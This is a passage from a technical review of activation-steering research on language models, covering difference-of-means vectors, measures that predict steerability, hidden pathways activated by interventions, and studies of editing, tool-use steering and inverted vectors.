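| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

So even in the best datasets, the steering vector accounts for only about a quarter of the squared length of a typical difference. It describes the individual examples poorly but is still useful for steering.

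### A stable average of scattered examples

Braun compared vectors built from small samples with a vector built from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The last column of the table explains this result, which might otherwise seem to justify averaging.

This shows that the average is stable, not that it represents its members. The difference is the same as that between a standard error and a standard deviation. Write each difference as d = s + e, where s is the true average and e is the example's deviation from it. The deviations stay the same size however many examples the researcher collects, but the squared error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Its cosine with the true average is therefore about

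1 / √(1 + r/n)

where r is the average squared length of e divided by the squared length of s. If the differences are four times as long as s, then r = 15, and 100 pairs give a cosine of 0.93, although a single difference has a cosine of only 0.25. (Braun drew the small samples from the same 500 pairs, which raises the measured cosines slightly.)

This stability rules out too few examples as the reason steering fails on the hard datasets. If 250 pairs already give nearly the same vector as 500, adding more examples of the same kind won't help, though different examples might.

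### Separation along the mean line

The other predictor is the discriminability index, d′, which measures how well the two classes separate along the line through their means:

d′ = distance between the projected means / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the two classes along the line. If both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, a d′ of 2 leaves 16% of each class on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a d′ of 1 leaves 31%. In the most steerable datasets the classes were completely separate, and in the least steerable they overlapped heavily.

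Unlike directional agreement, d′ does not depend on how the activations are paired. Suppose the two activations in every pair differ by exactly 1 along the line, but the questions shift both by an amount with a standard deviation of 2. Then d′ is only 0.5 and the classes overlap heavily, even though adding the steering vector moves every negative activation exactly onto its positive partner. In practice, the two measures were correlated across the 36 datasets.

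The thesis also reports that the classes in a hard dataset separate completely along the Fisher direction. This doesn't show that the model represents the behaviour clearly, because the direction was fitted to the same 1,000 activations it separates, and 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions can almost always be separated perfectly, whatever their labels.

### How well the two measures predict steering

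Braun and colleagues found that both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of wrong-way inputs. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated the test in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, using 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Directional agreement correlated with steering success at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A measure related to d′, which counts the spread in all directions and not only along the mean line, correlated with success at 0.69 to 0.82. Across all six models, the correlations were still 0.65 and 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets.

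Some of this correlation may be arithmetic. When the individual activation differences point in different directions, their average is short. Both teams measure how much the logit difference changes for a given multiple of the steering vector, so a shorter vector has a smaller effect unless researchers first rescale all the vectors to the same length. Chen and colleagues blame the same shrinkage for the weakness of the mean vector in their image tasks. A researcher can correct for shrinkage by increasing the steering strength, but that wouldn't help if the vector pointed the wrong way.

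The share of inputs that steering shifts in the wrong direction is better evidence. For small shifts, doubling the vector's length doubles its effect on every input without changing the sign, so a short vector shouldn't by itself shift more inputs the wrong way. Datasets with low directional agreement still had more of these inputs.

The average can be good even when agreement is low. In the basic prompt type, one activation in each pair comes from the token "A" and the other from the token "B", so each difference contains the behaviour shift, b, plus or minus the difference between the two letters, a. If the letters are balanced across examples, the letter differences cancel and the average is exactly b. But if a is perpendicular to b and twice as long, the letter difference gives every example a cosine of only 0.45 with that average, even though the behaviour shift is identical in all of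 them.

Braun's prompt types partly test this idea. In prompts without an appended answer, the two activations in a pair don't come from different letters. Agreement was much higher for these prompts, and vectors from as few as ten pairs were close to the full vector. Although agreement predicts which behaviours can be steered, raising it by changing the prompt did not make steering better or more reliable. The comparison is confounded, because these prompts also contain instructions or worked examples that probably add the same shift to every difference.

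Bhattarai and Alhanai also ran a simulation in which they knew the true direction of the concept. Directional agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the average recovered that direction. This supports the idea that low agreement is a sign of a bad estimate, but they assumed that a single true direction exists, which is part of what the critics dispute. Both teams say their results are correlational and don't establish a cause.

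### Does one peak in the lengths rule out several groups?

The thesis argues that complex multimodal distributions do not explain why some behaviours steer badly. Its evidence is that the distribution of the lengths of the activation differences has a single peak in all 36 datasets, and that once the lengths are rescaled by their mean, the distributions look much the same for easy-to-steer and hard-to-steer behaviours.

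This doesn't follow, because vectors of the same length can point in different directions. In the first section's two-cluster example, the individual differences (4, 2) and (−4, 2) point in very different directions, but both have a length of √20, or about 4.5. A plot of the lengths would show one sharp peak, and so would a plot for five perpendicular groups of equally long vectors.

The lengths show that one strength could suit most examples in a dataset if the direction were right, so badly matched strengths are a less likely cause of the failures.

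Cosines with the average can also fail to show the groups. In the same example, every difference has the same cosine with the average, so these cosines have a single peak. The cosines between pairs of differences would show the groups, because they are 1 within a group and −0.6 between groups. The thesis defines this pairwise measure but bases its conclusion about multimodality on the lengths.

A plot of the pairwise cosines would show two groups because of the answer letters alone, since half the differences contain plus a and half contain minus a. Groups would support the claim that a behaviour has several distinct forms only if they remained among examples with the same lettering.

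### Explanations that don't blame the average

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show how poor data can produce a misleading vector. They used questions about social norms, with the answers A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They built vectors to move four models from one answer to another, then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which meaning.

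With the original lettering, the vectors shifted the log ratio of the answers' probabilities by 4.63 toward the target. When the team assigned all three meanings to new letters, the effect on the intended meaning fell to −0.33 or −0.97, depending on the arrangement, but the vectors still pushed toward the original letters by about 3. This shows that the vectors mostly encoded the letter rather than the norm. A component with 15% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96% of this letter effect.

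The problem here came from the examples rather than the averaging. They all used the same lettering, so the letter could not cancel out, and neither could the confounds described earlier. On a different dataset, of moral judgements, the vectors mostly followed the meaning. Tan and colleagues balanced their labels and still found a bias, so balancing may not be enough.

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful vector often exists but takes many trials to find, because the best layer and strength vary between concepts. They used 500 activation differences per concept and found that steering was more likely to work well at layers with high agreement. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to get close to the best result by about 40%. Tests that fix one layer for every behaviour, as Tan's and Braun's did, could therefore make steering look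 worse than it is. However, Tan and colleagues checked all the layers and found that the best one was much the same for many datasets.

Tuning didn't remove the problem of scattered directions either. Robertson and colleagues found that, for some concepts, the differences pointed in similar directions within a question but rotated from one question to the next. The more they rotated, the worse the best vector performed (a correlation of −0.46). This accounts for about a fifth of the variation between concepts, which supports the critics but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

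In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute failures of steering by addition to overlap between concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, and moving along one affects others. For each input, they split the steering vector into a part along that input's ideal shift and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part may help or hinder, depending on the other concepts present. They prove, under their assumptions, that one can estimate the size of this part but not whether it will help.

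On this account, two vectors equally well aligned with the ideal shift can have different results. But using a general vector in place of an input's own ideal shift also introduces a sideways part, so the theory doesn't rule out averaging as part of the cause. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) similarly traces wrong-way effects to a small part of the mean vector, 1% to 5% of its squared length, to which later layers respond erratically.

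Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no link between separation and steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of Marie Curie. The separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour. However, they did not divide the separation by the spread, so it is not comparable to d′. They also scored the final answers rather than the change that steering caused, so the scores include behaviour that the model shows without steering. The result is a reason not to use raw distance as a predictor, but it is only weak evidence about directional agreement.

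### Averaging or using one vector for everything?

Averaging alone can't make a vector help on one input and hurt on another. If the later layers computed a fixed linear score for the behaviour, adding the same vector would change that score by the same amount on every input, regardless of how the researcher obtained the vector. The effect can change sign only if the score's meaning changes between inputs, as with the answer letters, or if the later layers respond differently to the same vector.

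The critics' objection is therefore to using one vector for every input. A vector from a trained classifier or a single example would have the same limitation. Im and Li proved that, among constant vectors, the mean difference is the best at moving negative activations to their positive partners. To show that averaging causes the failures, a critic needs to show that vectors suited to particular inputs push fewer of those inputs the wrong way.

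### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The comparisons that Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues made between cluster-based vectors and a single mean come closest. But higher accuracy overall doesn't reveal which inputs improved, and clustering changes several things at once. A better experiment would use the same training pairs, layer and strength throughout, rescale all the vectors to the same length, and record the effect on each test input for four kinds of vector:

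- the mean of all the training differences;
- the mean of the cluster nearest to the input, with the clusters formed from activations recorded before any answer;
- the mean of a random group of the same size as that cluster;
- a vector made from the input's own question, averaged over both letterings so that the letters cancel.

The random groups are needed because smaller samples give noisier averages. With 250 pairs in five groups, each mean is taken over only 50 differences. In a hard dataset, where the differences are four times as long as their average, a random group's mean would have a cosine of about 0.88 with the true average. Cluster means improve on the overall mean only if the gain from clustering outweighs this added noise.

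If the right shift differs between inputs, cluster means should push fewer inputs the wrong way than the overall mean or the means of the random groups. Repeating the test with more clusters would help show whether the shift differs by group or varies smoothly, as it did for the medoids. If the clusters do no better than the random groups, something other than averaging probably causes the failures.

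A steering vector computed from an input's own question involves no averaging over other questions. If such vectors also push many inputs the wrong way, averaging can't be the main cause of the failures. The model may not represent the behaviour in those questions, or adding a vector may not be able to change it. Testing a probe on new questions could help distinguish these two explanations by showing whether the activations contain information about the behaviour.

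The experiment also needs control vectors that should have no effect on behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) provides a good example. Over 109 combinations of settings, difference-of-means vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, whereas random vectors of the same length moved it by 0.001. Vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels also had almost no effect, so the gain came from the contrast between the classes rather than the size of the disturbance.

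Researchers should report results separately for each answer letter, and count both the inputs that a new vector fixes and those that it breaks. Suppose steering with the overall mean moves 175 of 500 inputs the wrong way, and steering with cluster means fixes 60 of those but breaks 55 others. The share that move the wrong way would fall only from 35% to 34%, even though switching vectors changed the outcome for 115 inputs.

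## Does a successful shift show what the model uses?

Successful steering is the best argument that defenders of averaging have. Steering with Marks and Tegmark's difference of means made Llama 2 label false statements TRUE. In other tests, random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the usual inference that if moving activations along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, this is evidence that the corresponding representation influences it.

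A successful shift is some evidence of what the model uses, because it shows that the later layers respond to the vector, at least when it is added to the activations the researcher tested. A probe can't show this, because a property can be readable from activations without affecting the output. For this reason, *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

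Researchers usually want to conclude from a successful shift that the model relies on the same direction when it processes ordinary inputs. That follows only if the model computes the new answer from the shifted activation in the same way as it would from an ordinary input. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered activations in a straight line between weekdays, the odd outputs showed that something was wrong. But a shift can also produce exactly the right output through a different computation, and then the output doesn't reveal the problem.

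### A network small enough to check by hand

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example with three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the four entries of an activation h, and outputs 0 if the sum is negative:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

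The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a score above 0 means class A. Each class has two members. The mean of A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the mean of B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference of means is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
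| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Judged by the scores, adding δ turns both members of B into As. But B₁'s whole score then comes from unit 3, which receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Unit 1 receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and unit 2 receives exactly 0, so both are inactive. Unit 3 is inactive for all four natural activations, so the network never uses it to recognise a real A. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway.

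They conclude that the shift crosses the boundary only through the hidden pathway, but this is true only of B₁. B₂ crosses through unit 1, as A₁ does, and with the same score.

### The average of two members is not a member

The following calculation uses the same weights but is not in the paper. At A's mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), unit 1 receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0, unit 2 receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and unit 3 receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The score is 0, so the network does not classify the average of the two A members as an A.

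In this example, however, the score is zero only when the mixture is exactly even. A mixture with share t of A₁ and 1 − t of A₂ scores t/2 − 1/4 when t is above one half, and 1/2 − t when it is below. If class A had three copies of A₁ and two of A₂, its mean would score 0.05 and just pass.

This calculation also weakens a check that Grant and colleagues use. They move each shifted activation to the nearest weighted average of A's members, find that it no longer counts as an A, and conclude that the original effect came from leaving the natural region. But for both B₁ + δ and B₂ + δ, the nearest weighted average is A's mean. Both shifted activations fail the check because that mean scores 0, even though B₂ + δ crossed through a unit that real As use.

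Choosing a separate shift for each input avoids the problem. Adding (1, 0, 0, 0) to B₁ gives A₁, and adding (0, 1, 0, −1) to B₂ gives A₂. These two shifts are perpendicular, and their average is δ. So in this network, averaging causes the problem, as its critics claim.

### Swapping values instead of adding a vector

Instead of adding a vector, researchers can use an interchange intervention, which copies part of the model's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue that a successful interchange analysis implies an ability to control the model, but not the reverse. Steering can act on a part of the network that has the same value for every possible input and so can't carry information about the input. For example, unit 3 always outputs 0, so swapping its output between natural inputs never changes anything,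 but steering can turn it on.

Swaps can activate hidden pathways too. Copying the second entry of A₂ into A₁ gives (1, 1, 1, 0). Every entry comes from a real member of A, but unit 3 now outputs 1 and the total score is 2, four times the highest natural score. Grant and colleagues prove that if the natural activations fill a convex region, swapping entries is guaranteed to stay inside it only when the region is a box aligned with the axes. In a disc of radius 1, for instance, taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

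Researchers often swap activation values along learned directions rather than in single entries. This method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for directions along which copying values from one input to another changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call any departure of an altered activation from the natural distribution "divergence", and they found it with every method they measured. For differences of means, they repeated an earlier experiment on how language models link entities with their attributes, using Llama 3 8B, 100 contexts and four token positions at every layer. They compared the shifted activations with the natural ones that the shift should reproduce, mainly using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that points in one set must move to form the other. This distance was larger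 than the distance between two sets of natural activations, and the same was true for activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder and for DAS.

The team points out that these distances don't show that the experiments were wrong, because an activation can move far without affecting anything. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect on the layer. The small network has such a direction, (2, 0, 5, −3). Adding it to A₁ gives (3, 0, 6, −3), which resembles none of the natural activations, but every unit in the next layer receives the same input as before. Adding a hundred times this vector would also leave those inputs unchanged.

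This is a substantial reply to the objection that averages describe unnatural states. A class mean's distance from real activations matters only to the extent that later layers respond to it. The harm also depends on the claim being made. Adding (2, 0, 5, −3) doesn't affect a claim about what the layer computes as a whole, but it would mislead someone studying how much each entry of the activation contributes.

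Harmful divergence can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, to their network, along with a number v from the surrounding context that favours C. With natural activations, the network answers C only when v is above 1.25. With B₁ + δ, the hidden unit also feeds into C, so the network answers C whenever v is above 0.75. A researcher who tested the vector at v = 0.5 would get the answer A (by a tie-break with B) and count a success. At v = 1, the same vector produces C, which no natural input would produce there. More varied tests make such surprises less likely, but they can't cover every context.

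### Penalising divergence

Grant and colleagues address this by adding a penalty when training DAS. For each altered activation, they average natural activations that have the intended values of the relevant variables, and penalise the altered activation's distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy.

In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut the divergence along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The directions it produced also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. This is the paper's best evidence that divergence does harm in practice, although the task was very simple.

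One weakness of the target is that it is itself an average. In the small network, if class is the only relevant variable, the target for A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network rejects. The language model experiment seems to have avoided this problem by generating a matching text for each intervention and using the real activation from that text as the target.

The team acknowledges that less divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that the penalty treats harmless and harmful divergence alike. The penalty also can't be applied directly to a plain difference of means, which has no training step.

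### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Studying harmful divergence in a real model requires knowing which successes came about in the wrong way, and researchers normally can't tell. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by building hidden pathways into four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks included choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

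Each planted unit computes max(0, u·x − b), where x is the input to a later layer and u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is just above the largest value of u·x on any test prompt, so the unit outputs 0 on all of them and the model behaves as before. An intervention that pushes u·x above b turns the unit on. Liu and Chen then switch the planted units off and check whether the answer flips back. If it does, the intervention changed the answer through the planted units rather than the mechanism the model normally uses.

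They planted four kinds of pathway. The first consists of new units that are normally inactive. The second sends its signal through a single existing neuron, and the third spreads the signal over 64 neurons. The fourth, called in-range, spreads it over 128 neurons and keeps each neuron's activation within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen then compared ways of detecting shifts that succeed through the wrong mechanism. The simplest measures the distance from the altered activation to the nearest natural one. A test proposed by Grant and colleagues takes the part of the altered activation that deviates from nearby natural ones, adds it to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. Liu and Chen's own method, clamping, reruns the later layers while holding each neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer,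 then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. A variant first moves the later activity onto a local approximation of the natural manifold.

The table gives the results for the pronoun task in Pythia-6.9B. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Planted pathway | Distance | Grant and colleagues' test | Clamping | Manifold step, then clamping |
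|---|---|---|---|---|
| New silent units | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One existing neuron | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 128 neurons, in range | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

On this task, distance from natural activations did worse than chance in all four models at identifying genuine successes, because the wrong-mechanism successes lay closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, this distance is a poor way to check whether steering worked through the model's own mechanism.

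Clamping did well on the first three kinds of pathway, but these push neurons outside their natural range, which is what clamping is designed to detect. In-range pathways are harder to detect: for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, clamping scored only 0.39 on them, and the manifold step raised this to 0.48. No method reliably detects in-range pathways in every model.

Training an intervention makes the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with any of the first three kinds of pathway, the planted units supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of its successes. DAS is optimised only to produce the right output, so it uses whichever pathway does that most easily. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the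 directions that carried the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes depended on the planted units, even with the penalty.

A difference of means has an advantage here because it is computed without using the model's output. The resulting direction can still activate a hidden pathway by accident, but the method does not select for directions that do.

Liu and Chen found support for this in unmodified models. They added differences of means at up to five times full strength and counted the successes in which out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural lead. These made up at most 0.2% of successes for any model and task. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% for in-range ones. The result is therefore good evidence that mean differences rarely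 depend on hidden pathways with out-of-range activity in these tasks, but almost no evidence about in-range combinations. Liu and Chen also examined only certain neurons at the last token, so they would have missed a pathway that runs through attention.

### Edits that succeed in the wrong place

Researchers also use successful edits to argue that a concept is located in a particular part of the model. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument on Alpaca-7B, an older chat model with 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

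They first steered by adding differences of means at the 16 selected heads, which made the answers more truthful while keeping them informative. This worked much better than adding them at 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. The comparison is weaker evidence that the selected heads hold the concept than it looks, because the same activations determine both the choice of heads and the vectors. A head whose probe does badly will probably also give a noisy difference of means, so an edit there may fail because the vector is poor rather than because the head is the wrong place to edit.

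Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location by training it to make truthful answers more likely and untruthful ones less likely. At the 16 selected heads, the trained edits worked about as well as tuning all the heads. At 16 random heads, they were often just as good. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. At five of these, none of which had an accurate probe, a trained edit at that head alone matched tuning all the heads.

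If many unrelated places work equally well, success at one of them can't show that the concept is there. The trained edits are much more flexible than a steering vector. As the paper describes them, the strength of each edit depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, even when the edit changes only one head. A "single-head" edit may therefore use information about truthfulness from the other 31. This makes it less surprising that random heads work, but a successful edit still doesn't show that the edited head contains the information. The selected heads did perform slightly better than random ones on multiple-choice questions.

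### Control without description

Many people who steer models want a dependable way to change behaviour and don't need to know where a concept is or how the model normally uses it. For this, an unusual route to the right output may be acceptable, as Liu and Chen note. The worst-case guarantee for δ is also about control, since it concerns which way the model's score moves and not whether the result resembles a natural activation.

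In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a shift that controls a model without cleanly describing what the model uses. They wanted language models to make fewer unnecessary calls to tools such as web search and code execution. Their models wrote a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", before each step. Within each example, the team averaged the activations at each kind of heading and subtracted the tool average from the reasoning average. They then averaged these differences over examples.

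Adding this vector reduced tool use in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, and removing the activations' component along it increased tool use in all 15. On mathematics problems, adding it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35 per question, while accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. However, the vector described the model's tool use badly. Its cosines with activations at tool steps were widely scattered and had two peaks, whereas those activations should consistently point away from the vector if tool use were a simple linear feature.

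Adding the vector also reduced accuracy on questions that needed up-to-date information, by 10 to 14 percentage points in all five models. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the models needed to search to answer these questions. But removing the component reduced accuracy on them too, by 9 to 15 points, even though the models then searched more. The vector evidently affects something besides the decision to use a tool.

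A vector can also detect a concept well but steer the model away from it when added. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed differences of means at individual attention heads in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of five concepts in each model, they found three vectors that separated the classes well but had the reverse of the expected effect when added. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 97% of the time, but the more of it they added, the less the model favoured wealth-seeking answers.

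An air conditioner runs mostly when the room is hot, but turning it on cools the room. Some heads may likewise respond to a concept by counteracting it. Torop and colleagues don't establish this, but they found that adding an inverted vector usually made later heads' activations look as if the concept were absent, before the model had written a word. They used this effect to decide which vectors to reverse in a standard method that steers many heads at once. Reversing them improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments.

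The 45 inverted vectors show that accurate detection at a head doesn't guarantee even the direction of the effect. The guarantee for δ doesn't cover these cases, because its assumptions fail for a head that works against a concept. The team searched for the strongest cases, so the 45 vectors don't show how common the problem is.
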